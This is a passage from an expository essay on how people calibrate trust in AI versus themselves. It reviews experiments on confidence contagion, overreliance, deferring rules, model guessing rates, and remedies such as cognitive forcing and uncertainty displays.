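An AI can also change people's confidence in themselves by showing how confident it is. In the experiment Koch describes, from *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people used details such as a person's age, education and occupation to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and about 80% confident on average.

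Even in the AI stage, people gave their own answer and said how sure they were of it before they saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The researchers could therefore measure how sure people were of their own judgement as well as the AI's.

During the AI stage, people's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's confidence of 80%. Most of this shift remained after the AI was removed. It made no difference whether the AI gave advice, acted as an equal partner, or made the decisions while people watched.

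Participants were right about 64% of the time throughout, so for most of them, moving towards 80% confidence meant becoming more overconfident. Of the 270 participants, 201 were overconfident during the AI stage but still less confident than the AI. At the start, more confident participants were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17), but this correlation almost disappeared in the later stages.

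When people learned after each answer whether it was right, their confidence moved less towards the AI's, and in the final stage it no longer clearly differed from where it had started. The feedback gave them better evidence about their own ability than the AI's confidence could.

Li and colleagues think people were imitating the AI's confidence, as people have been shown to imitate each other's when they make decisions together. They note that some participants who had been more confident than the AI became less so, which a general boost in confidence from having an AI around wouldn't explain. However, people who are unusually confident at one time tend to be less so the next, and the others may have grown more confident with practice. To rule out these explanations, the experiment needed a group that made all 120 predictions without an AI.

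If people do borrow an AI's confidence, this can weaken the loop, because someone who becomes surer of her own answers has a smaller trust gap. Among participants whose AI acted as an adviser, those with the worst calibration more often stuck to a wrong answer when the AI was right. An AI that often expressed doubt might have a different effect, since its users could become less sure of themselves as well as of the AI.

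People adopted far more of the AI's confidence for joint answers than for their own. When the AI advised them, their average confidence in their own first answers differed from the AI's by about 8 points, but their confidence in the final joint answers differed by only 3. A person may therefore take on most of an AI's certainty about a joint answer while remaining less sure of what she could do alone.

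### Who gets the blame for a mistake?

When a joint decision turns out to be wrong, a person can lose trust in the AI, in herself, or in both. If she mainly blames herself, the AI's mistakes will lower her trust in herself more than her trust in the AI.

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, describe a vicious cycle in which people blame themselves for a bad AI's mistakes and continue to rely on it. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the study, people's self-confidence rose when they learned that a decision had been right and fell when they learned it had been wrong. When the AI became less accurate, more of the joint decisions failed, and people's self-confidence fell. People with less self-confidence were also more likely to accept the AI's suggestions.

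Suppose the analyst's chatbot gets worse, and several reports go badly. She lowers her opinion of the chatbot from 80 to 70, but she also lowers her opinion of herself from 55 to 40 because she thinks she should have caught the errors. Her trust gap grows from 25 points to 30, even though the chatbot got worse and her own ability hasn't changed.

Chong and colleagues also found that self-confidence mattered more than confidence in the AI when people decided whether to accept its suggestions. Wiczorek and Meyer found the reverse, that only trust mattered, while Colombatto and colleagues found that both mattered about equally. The trust gap is a useful summary of what people believe, but how much weight they give to trust in the AI and to self-confidence depends on the task.

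A more recent experiment found no sign of self-blame. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, had 80 people judge 300 times whether a picture contained more orange or more blue, with the help of an automated assistant. The assistant's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over the experiment for some participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the others. Participants learned the right answer each time, and rated both the assistant and themselves after every ten pictures.

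Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the assistant's, so they must have been following it. But neither their trust in it nor their confidence in themselves changed noticeably as its accuracy changed. People who had started with a perfect assistant still trusted it more than the others did, even after it had become no better than chance.

This makes a steadily widening gap seem less likely, at least within one session. A gap might instead open when someone first sees an AI do well, then stay about the same. If so, people who first tried a chatbot on something it was good at could keep trusting it with work it does badly. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because judging colours is a simple perceptual task and people may not have cared much whether they were good at it.

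### People who trust themselves too much

Not everyone ends up trusting the machine more. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described what they called algorithm aversion: people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it outperform a person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

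Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore reported what they called algorithm appreciation. People changed their estimates more when they thought advice came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters followed the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which reduced their accuracy.

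These findings conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues mostly studied people who hadn't. People can also prefer an algorithm to another adviser while trusting themselves more than either. Someone who expects an algorithm to score 70, a stranger 60 and herself 80 appreciates algorithms but has a negative trust gap. *Humans and Algorithms Detecting Fake News* likewise describes people as reluctant to follow an algorithm, especially when they don't trust it to do better than they would.

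People's beliefs about how well humans and AI do a task may matter more than a general liking or dislike of machines. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, propose that people use advice in two stages. They first decide whether to pay attention to it, and these beliefs affect that decision. If they do take the advice into account, they use it in much the same way whether it came from a person or an AI.

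Thinking well of a machine can also help people benefit more from it. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a simulated facial recognition system. Those with a favourable view of the system improved more when they could use it. But they gave their views at the end of the first experiment, so some may have liked the system because it had helped them.

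The clearest evidence that overconfidence can lead people to rely on AI too little comes from a 2023 study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, which gave 249 people logic questions with advice from an AI. Participants who overestimated their own performance relied too little on the advice and did worse than they could have. A tutorial helped them judge themselves more accurately and use the advice better, but it may have made reliance worse among people who had underestimated themselves.

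Fernandes and colleagues' participants also overrated their own ability at logic problems, yet they expected ChatGPT to outperform them by more than it would. A person who overrates both herself and the AI will rely on it too much if she overrates the AI more, and too little if she overrates herself more.

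## When is it right to trust the AI over oneself?

People should trust an AI over themselves on a question when it is more likely than they are to answer correctly. In experiments where the AI outperformed people working alone, people using the AI still did worse on average than the AI by itself, so many of them would have done better by deferring to it more. But an AI that is better on average can be worse on a particular question, and several leading models guess on at least half of the questions they can't answer correctly.

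### The case for deferring

Trusting an AI more than oneself may reflect an accurate view of one's own ability. If the analyst used to expect a score of 70 for a market report written alone, and now correctly expects 55, her loss of confidence has corrected an earlier overestimate.

This objection leads to a simple rule: follow the AI when its chance of being right on this question is higher than your own.

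Suppose the analyst and an AI each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI gets 90 right and she gets 70, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 63 | 7 |
| Analyst wrong | 27 | 3 |

The analyst and the AI disagree on 34 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of those. The analyst may have been 70% sure of an answer, but once she learns that the AI disagrees, her chance of being right is 7 in 34, or about 21%.

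If she copies the AI every time, she scores 90. If she sticks to her own answer whenever they disagree, she scores 70, and if she overrides the AI on a random half of their disagreements, she scores 80. Overriding can raise her score only if she does it mostly when the AI is wrong:

change in score = 7 × (share of wrong advice she overrides) − 27 × (share of right advice she overrides)

To beat the AI, she has to be about four times as likely to override it when it is wrong as when it is right.

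She can do this if she knows where the AI is weak. Suppose 20 of the questions are about local regulations, which she knows well, and the overall scores are the same as before.

| Questions | AI right | Analyst right | Right if she overrides only on regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 general questions | 78 | 52 | 78 |
| 20 on local regulations | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| All 100 | 90 | 70 | 96 |

She scores 6 points higher than the AI by checking 20 of its answers and accepting the other 80, although the AI is much better than she is overall.

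What a person adds to the AI's judgement depends on knowing something the AI doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, models how much a person's information overlaps with the AI's. When the overlap is low, even someone who uses the AI's advice imperfectly benefits from it, and the two together can do better than either alone. Once the AI is good enough, it should decide by itself, because people's errors in using its advice outweigh the benefit of their extra information.

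### Do people add anything to the AI?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

The second result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

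One of the experiments used the same design for different tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds.

| Accuracy | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Someone who always knew which of the two to believe | 88% | 95% |

The last row is a rough upper limit, calculated by assuming that the errors were independent. People came close to that limit on birds but fell far short of it on hotel reviews, where they would have done better by copying the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The meta-analysis doesn't test this, but it is plausible, since people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding who is right when the AI disagrees with them.

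Most of these experiments used older classification systems, not chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse experiments on generative AI, and found much the same. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35, or −0.20 without the outliers).

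That is a demanding comparison, because people can't be sure beforehand whether they or the AI will do better. The agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. A bigger limitation is that the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers. These take time to appear, so most of the experiments probably tested models well behind today's. If newer models are stronger than people at more tasks, deferring will be right in more cases.

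People did better when they and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. People can also contribute without overriding the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than people or models alone, because people and models made different kinds of mistakes.

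### Experts who ignored good advice

In an experiment by Goh and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone scored much higher than they did. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it, and that GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In Chen, Li and colleagues' *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. They had advice from GPT-4, and the researchers had arranged for that advice to be right 80% of the time.

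| | Trained tutors | People recruited online |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Accuracy with AI (average of four versions) | 72% | 76% |

Both groups would have scored 80% by copying the AI. The tutors caught more of its mistakes, but they also rejected more of its good advice, which was four times as common as the bad. Their training didn't justify rejecting more, since without AI they were no more accurate than the other group. The difference in how much the two groups gained could be due to chance, though. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist supplied the right answers, so some of the tutors' "mistakes" may have been reasonable disagreements about what makes praise effective.

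*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10 datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, including those of dermatologists and doctors looking for lesions during colonoscopies. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people's first answer, they mostly kept their own, whether or not the AI was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials, and people overrode it on about 30%.

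The calculation from the analyst's 100 questions also works here. The last column shows the ratio people needed to do better than the AI, which is their chance of overriding wrong advice divided by their chance of overriding right advice.

| | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice overridden | Ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues (when the AI disagreed) | 66% | 80% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
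| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (all trials) | 28% | 39% | 1.4 | 3.0 |

People in both could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to benefit from overriding the AI. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI disagreed with people's first answer in about 34 of every 100 cases. The first answer was right in 13 of those and the AI's in 21, while people's final answers were right in about 17 or 18. The advice helped them, but following it every time would have helped more. These figures are averages, and in some of the datasets people with advice did better than the AI.

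These results seem to conflict with Shaw and Nave's experiments, in which people followed most of a chatbot's wrong answers. Timing may partly explain the difference. Berger and colleagues' figures are for people who already had an answer, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before thinking about the puzzle. People may defend an answer they have already reached, but accept an AI's answer if they see it before working out their own.

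### Better on average, but on this question?

The analyst's 96 depended on knowing that the AI was weak on local regulations. She can't learn that from an AI's average score, or from its answers if they all have the same assured tone. The rule would be much easier to follow if the AI said when it didn't know.

Models differ enormously in this respect. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall run by a firm that compares AI models. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know:

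guessing rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

The firm calls this the "hallucination rate". In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate also varies with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% at high reasoning effort and about 4% at medium.

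A guessing rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong, because it leaves out all the questions the model gets right. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, these figures show roughly what a user would see:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Chance that a full answer is right |
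|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 87% |

Fable 5.2 gives the most correct answers, but about one in eight of its full answers is wrong. Argon gives far fewer correct answers, but its full answers are nearly always right, and when it doesn't give one, the user knows to look elsewhere. Someone who can't check anything might prefer Argon, while someone who can check easily would get more from Fable. The questions are hard, so all four models should do better in ordinary use.

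How closely to check also depends on what a mistake would cost. An answer is worth checking if

chance it is wrong × chance the check finds the mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of the check

Suppose a wrong figure in the market report would cost $500 to fix, and a $30 check finds 80% of mistakes. If the figure has a 21% chance of being wrong, as Opus 5.5's full answers do in the table, the check saves $84 on average and is worth making. If the chance is 4%, as with Argon, the check saves only $16 on average, which is less than it costs.

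Someone who has learned how far to trust one model may have to learn again with the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate of OpenAI's models had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%.

The trend still favours deferring to AI more often. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones on an earlier version of the test. Fable 5.2 now gives more than six right answers for every wrong one, even though the firm has since removed the questions that had become too easy.

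### Costs that one decision does not show

The rule treats each question separately. Someone who follows it every time could still contribute to two problems that no single decision reveals.

Everyone who uses the same model may make the same mistakes. Suppose two colleagues each have a 90% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right. If they work independently and agree, their answer is about 99% likely to be right. If they both copy the answer from the same chatbot, they will always agree, but the answer is still only 90% likely to be right. A manager who takes their agreement as confirmation will be too confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls this kind of error "correlation neglect", which means treating overlapping information as if it were independent.

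The professionals in Ma and colleagues' study may be an example. They all used the same agent and most ended up with the same flaw in their work, though the task itself may have made the mistake likely.

Asking someone else may help less than hoped. In Berger and colleagues' data, when the AI was wrong and one person disagreed with it, a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer still agreed with the AI 53% of the time. Some questions mislead both people and machines. A second AI may not be independent of the first either. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this about their own project, in which a Claude model audited the work of GPT models. Nobody seems to have measured how often users of the same chatbot make the same mistakes in ordinary work.

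People who always defer may also lose the ability to check the AI's work. The analyst could improve on the AI's 90 only because she got 18 of the 20 regulation questions right. If years of copying the AI's answers reduced that to 12, her checks would add nothing. If it fell to 10 and she kept overriding the AI, she would lower the joint score to 88. Even if she was right to defer each time, she could end up unable to notice when the AI was wrong.

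How much it matters to lose a skill depends on the skill. Few people regret that they can no longer do long division quickly, because calculators almost never get it wrong. If the AI becomes more reliable than the analyst on local regulations too, her firm loses little when she forgets them, unless it needs someone to take over when the AI is unavailable. The loss is serious where people still catch the AI's mistakes. It may be worse for beginners, who could be right to defer on every question and still never become good enough to catch mistakes. The Turkish students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot learned less in this way.

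### Three mistakes called "overreliance"

Researchers often define overreliance by its result. Chen and colleagues say a person overrelies whenever they follow the AI and it is wrong. By that definition, someone who sensibly copies an AI that is right 99% of the time overrelies on every question it gets wrong. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the people recruited online overrelied more than the tutors but also scored higher.

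The word covers three different mistakes: thinking too well of the AI, thinking too poorly of oneself, and deferring when one's own answer was more likely to be right. A person can make one without the others. In these examples, the analyst judges her chances and the AI's before comparing their answers:

| Real chance of being right (AI / analyst) | What she believes (AI / analyst) | What she does | Her mistake |
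|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 60% | 95% / 60% | Defers | Overrates the AI, but chooses well |
| 80% / 60% | 80% / 40% | Defers | Underrates herself, but chooses well |
| 55% / 65% | 80% / 65% | Defers | Overrates the AI and chooses badly |
| 55% / 65% | 55% / 40% | Defers | Underrates herself and chooses badly |
| 55% / 65% | 55% / 65% | Defers to save time | Believes the truth, but gives up some accuracy |
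| 80% / 60% | 80% / 90% | Overrides | Overrates herself and chooses badly |

The participants in Fernandes and colleagues' study fit the first row, since they overrated ChatGPT but would mostly have scored lower alone. The last row is underreliance, which may describe the tutors who rejected good advice.

Researchers can't distinguish the first five rows if they record only whether people followed wrong advice. They also need to know how accurate the AI and the person each were on that kind of question, and how accurate the person believed each to be. The distinction matters because a warning that AI makes mistakes could help the analyst in the third row, but might persuade the analyst in the second to override an AI that is more accurate than she is.

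## What helps people judge AI-assisted work better?

Some of the best evidence so far is for requiring people to give a reason before they accept an AI's suggestion. In a university class, students who had to give a reason accepted 41% of an AI's flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among other students, and they accepted just as many of its good ones. Explanations, warnings and uncertainty scores have a weaker record. Some remedies make people use AI less without helping them tell when it is wrong.

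The 2025 review *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* counts reliance as appropriate only if people follow the AI when its advice is helpful and ignore it when it isn't. A remedy can lead people to ignore more bad advice but also more good advice. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the analyst and the AI disagreed on 34, and the AI was right on 27 of those. If a warning led her to override the AI on a random fifth of their disagreements, she would gain about one right answer and lose about five. A researcher who counted only how often she followed wrong advice would think the warning had worked.

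### Thinking before accepting

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos brought "cognitive forcing" into research on AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to interrupt snap judgements. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

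| Found the right ingredient | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| When the AI was right (calculated from the other rows) | about 72% | about 67% | about 40% |
| Overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

When the AI was wrong, people who had to think first followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw its suggestion at once. But they were no more accurate overall, apparently because they also used its good suggestions less. The three ways of making people think first didn't differ significantly, so it is unclear whether answering first works better than waiting. Answering first may have a drawback, since people in Berger and colleagues' data mostly stuck to their first answer even when the AI was right.

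People found the forcing designs more complex. People who trusted and liked their version of the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. On the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly benefited. Their success rate when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Other people's rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

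*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reported a better result in a study of writing advice from a chatbot. Students in a data science course wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 gave each of them eight suggestions on it. The researchers had designed four to be bad: a theory with made-up references, an irrelevant data source, a wrong interpretation of possible results, and an unsuitable structure. The main comparison involved 129 students, who accepted or rejected each suggestion. Half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

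Students who gave reasons accepted far fewer bad suggestions and 86% of the good ones, compared with 81% in the other group. Since half of the suggestions were bad, the share of sensible decisions rose from 58% to just over 72%. The main drawback was that deciding took longer, with the median time rising from two minutes to five among students who didn't simply accept everything.

Many of the reasons students wrote were shallow. Students accepted bad suggestions with remarks like "worth adding", and some rejected all four suggestions with the same words, "Not really necessary". They were good at explaining what was wrong with the faulty interpretation of results, but worse at explaining the flaws that depended on context. Having to write a reason may therefore have helped partly because it slowed students down or made it tedious to accept everything. If the AI were usually right, the same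 requirement would take as much time but prevent fewer mistakes.

All the students also saw a note, similar to the one under many chatbots, that AI-generated content can include mistakes. Those who didn't have to give reasons still accepted 65% of the bad suggestions, so the note wasn't enough by itself.

Cognitive forcing has been less successful with longer work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some people first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

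People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors. They did significantly better than people who answered the "what if" questions, but not significantly better than people who had no questions. A model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks gave the opposite ranking, with the assumptions group least accurate. That model also showed people doing better on the tasks with errors, although the unadjusted figures show they did worse, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Whether or not they did, the experiment is weak evidence that forcing helps with plans. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to what worked.

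Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs didn't reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### Why explanations often fail

An explanation should help people catch an AI's mistakes by showing where the reasoning goes wrong, but only if they read it critically, which takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people instead form a general opinion of how competent the AI is, and may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. That would explain why, in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, longer explanations only raised people's confidence.

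Explanations are more useful when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Suppose the chatbot tells the analyst that a fifth of the bicycles sold last year were electric. If it points her to the line in an industry table, she can check the figure in ten seconds. If it gives her three paragraphs about conflicting estimates, she would have to redo the research to check them, so she will probably accept the figure without checking.

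The same reasoning may explain why the AI's explanations helped so much with the law school questions in Cohen and colleagues' experiment. Each question contained everything needed to check an argument, whereas most facts in a market report have to be checked against other sources.

Links to sources could make such facts easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations raised people's trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources had a more balanced effect. Holding back part of an explanation to make people think seems less promising. In *AI Watchdog*, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions worked better.

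### Showing how unsure the AI is

If people knew which answers an AI was unsure of, they could check those and accept the rest. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing this uncertainty. The 192 participants each answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which got four of them right. They could also open links or search the web. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw the uncertain words highlighted in red.

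| What people saw | Right answers | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 66% | 67% | 4.25 |
| One score for the whole answer | 62% | 66% | 4.09 |
| A score for each step | 65% | 67% | 3.96 |
| Highlighted words | 65% | 73% | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, including when it was wrong. People who saw a score for each step clicked links about 43% less and searched the web about 28% less than people who saw no scores. Perhaps they took the diagram as a sign that the answer had already been checked.

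Two of the displays made people less confident in their own answers without making those answers significantly worse. That may have been an improvement, since people were right about two-thirds of the time and rated their confidence above 4 out of 5. But the researchers didn't ask for confidence as a percentage, so there is no way to tell whether people's confidence matched their accuracy better.

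The confidence scores were probably part of the problem. The researchers used whatever scores the common methods produced, and language models often give high confidence to wrong answers. Wording that matched the model's internal confidence did help people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, but even a well-designed display can't help in this way if its scores are poor.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found similarly disappointing results in a randomised experiment with 400 people. The researchers tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertainty, and having the AI only imply the solution. These changes reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people's reliance more appropriate, so participants must have rejected some good advice as well as bad. In some cases, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the AI's advice.

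### Teaching people how accurate they are

Another approach leaves the AI alone and tries to correct people's confidence in themselves. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), researchers had 241 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, without AI, and compared three kinds of training with none:

- One group had to name a reason why each prediction might be wrong.
- One group could bet up to ten coins on each prediction.
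- One group first made 20 extra predictions, learned after each whether it was right, and saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

The groups that named reasons, got feedback or placed bets all became more accurate than the untrained group. Naming reasons and getting feedback also improved calibration, but betting didn't. Naming reasons was the most mentally demanding, and feedback took extra time. The untrained group had the worst calibration, yet its members were more satisfied that their confidence was about right than people in the two well-calibrated groups were.

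The researchers then tested the feedback with 117 people who got advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. After training, people rejected less of the AI's good advice and were more accurate than the AI alone, but they followed its bad advice about as often as before. The training made them more likely to go with the more confident answer, their own or the AI's. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, but led to more errors when the AI was confidently wrong.

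Some of the gain may have come from practice. Trained participants had made extra predictions and seen the right answers, and 78% of the answers they gave before seeing any advice were right. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a group that got the same practice without the information about its confidence.

Better self-knowledge also doesn't guarantee that people will check an AI's work. Colombatto and colleagues found that people's confidence in themselves or in the AI didn't predict how often they checked its advice on planning events.

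*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) proposes shaping people's self-confidence to improve the decisions they make with AI. That goal is slightly different from helping people judge accurately. Someone who overrates the AI might make better decisions if she also overrated herself, even though she would then be misjudging both.

People can also learn calibration from an AI's example. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 beginners estimated how likely it was that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They practised on 100 images with the right answers, then practised with a 94% accurate AI, then took a test alone. All used the same AI, but one group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another group saw corrected probabilities, usually close to 0% or 100%, and a third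 saw only its verdicts.

Only the group with the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' hardly changed. The researchers describe the improvement with log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)):

real log-odds = α × stated log-odds + β

Perfect calibration means α = 1 and β = 0, and an α below 1 means people's estimates are too extreme. In this group, α rose from 0.29 before participants saw the AI to 0.55 afterwards. On these averages, when participants said a cell was 95% likely to be cancerous, the real chance was about 73% before and about 83% afterwards.

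They seem mainly to have learned to be more cautious about everything, since their accuracy improved no more than the other groups'. Most of Li and colleagues' participants became more overconfident because their confidence drifted towards the AI's. The same drift may have been useful here, because the AI was cautious. But a display that understates an AI's reliability would mislead anyone trying to decide whether to defer to it. It is also unclear whether the caution lasts, or carries over to tasks that don't involve blood cells.

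### Feedback on how people use AI

*Designing Against Deskilling* tested a way to stop people from handing AI the work they were supposed to be learning to do. The researchers had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems, then solve six alone. The chatbot gave hints by default and the full answer only if someone asked for it.

There were five groups. One had no AI, and one had the chatbot with nothing added. A third had the chatbot and saw a short AI-written note after each problem. The note described how they had used the chatbot, which might be that they had read the working instead of doing it, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice next time. A fourth group had the chatbot and earned 10 points for a right answer if they had asked for nothing more than hints, 5 if they had asked for part of the solution, and 1 if they had asked for all of it. The points weren't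 worth any money. The fifth group had both the notes and the points.

| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Right on the test | Underestimated their test score by (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% | 0.93 |
| Chatbot only | 18% | 62% | 0.53 |
| Chatbot and notes | 13% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Chatbot and points | 15% | 58% | 0.68 |
| Chatbot, notes and points | 10% | 64% | 0.55 |

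The notes roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for the full answer to a problem, mostly by reducing repeated requests. After asking for one full answer, people without notes asked for the next one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with notes. People with notes also scored about 5 points higher on the test, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 11 points. Both effects were statistically significant on the one-sided tests the researchers had planned, but would narrowly miss significance on the more common two-sided tests.

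The notes didn't make practice with AI better than practice without it. The group with only notes scored about the same as the group with no AI, and the chatbot alone didn't clearly lower test scores. People in the notes groups didn't report more mental effort than those with the chatbot alone.

The points are the clearest example of a remedy that only reduces use. People with points but no notes asked the chatbot for help on 23% fewer problems than people with the chatbot alone, but points had no significant effect on how often people asked for full answers or on test scores. The points may also have discouraged people from asking for hints, even though hints didn't reduce their points.

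Neither notes nor points made people better at judging themselves. The groups didn't differ significantly in how far their predictions were from their scores, or in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The second comparison is rough because the researchers could calculate an AUC for only 401 people; the rest got all six problems right or all six wrong. The notes' lack of effect isn't surprising, since they covered only how much of the work people had handed over, not how good people were at fractions.

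Every group underestimated its score, which complicates the usual account that AI makes people overconfident. Many adults may expect to do badly at fractions and then do better, which leads to underestimates in Moore and Healy's account. Lowering these adults' confidence would make the error worse. People who felt less able to solve the problems also asked for full answers more often, so some of them might have relied on the chatbot less if they had known how capable they were.

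### Assistants that ask questions

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have learning modes that guide students with questions instead of just giving them answers. The best evidence for this approach is Bastani and colleagues' school experiment, in which an AI tutor that gave hints protected students' learning but didn't correct their beliefs about how much they had learned.

Eleftheriou and colleagues had more success with beliefs, using the chatbot that made people explain a concept themselves. In *Beyond Access* (2026), a small study of a statistics course, students with a guided assistant were also the best calibrated. Students with unrestricted access to a chatbot tended to be underconfident, and those with no chatbot overconfident. These results, which the researchers call exploratory, are another reason to doubt that unrestricted AI always makes people overconfident.

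*Designing Against Deskilling* cites research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them more dependent on the system. Students can also get round the restriction by opening an ordinary chatbot. In a creative task, an AI that asked questions preserved the quality of people's ideas and their sense of ownership, but the work felt harder. The extra effort may be acceptable for a student, but an analyst on a tight deadline will probably want the answer.

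### Lessons about AI

Few trials have measured whether teaching people how AI works helps them tell good answers from bad. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people learned about language models by playing the part of one, while 133 others were in a control group. The trained group rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 with the training and from 4.91 to 4.54 without it.

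That result doesn't show that anyone's trust became more accurate. Rating one's own AI literacy more highly isn't necessarily an improvement either, since participants in Fernandes and colleagues' study who rated their technical understanding highly overestimated their scores more.
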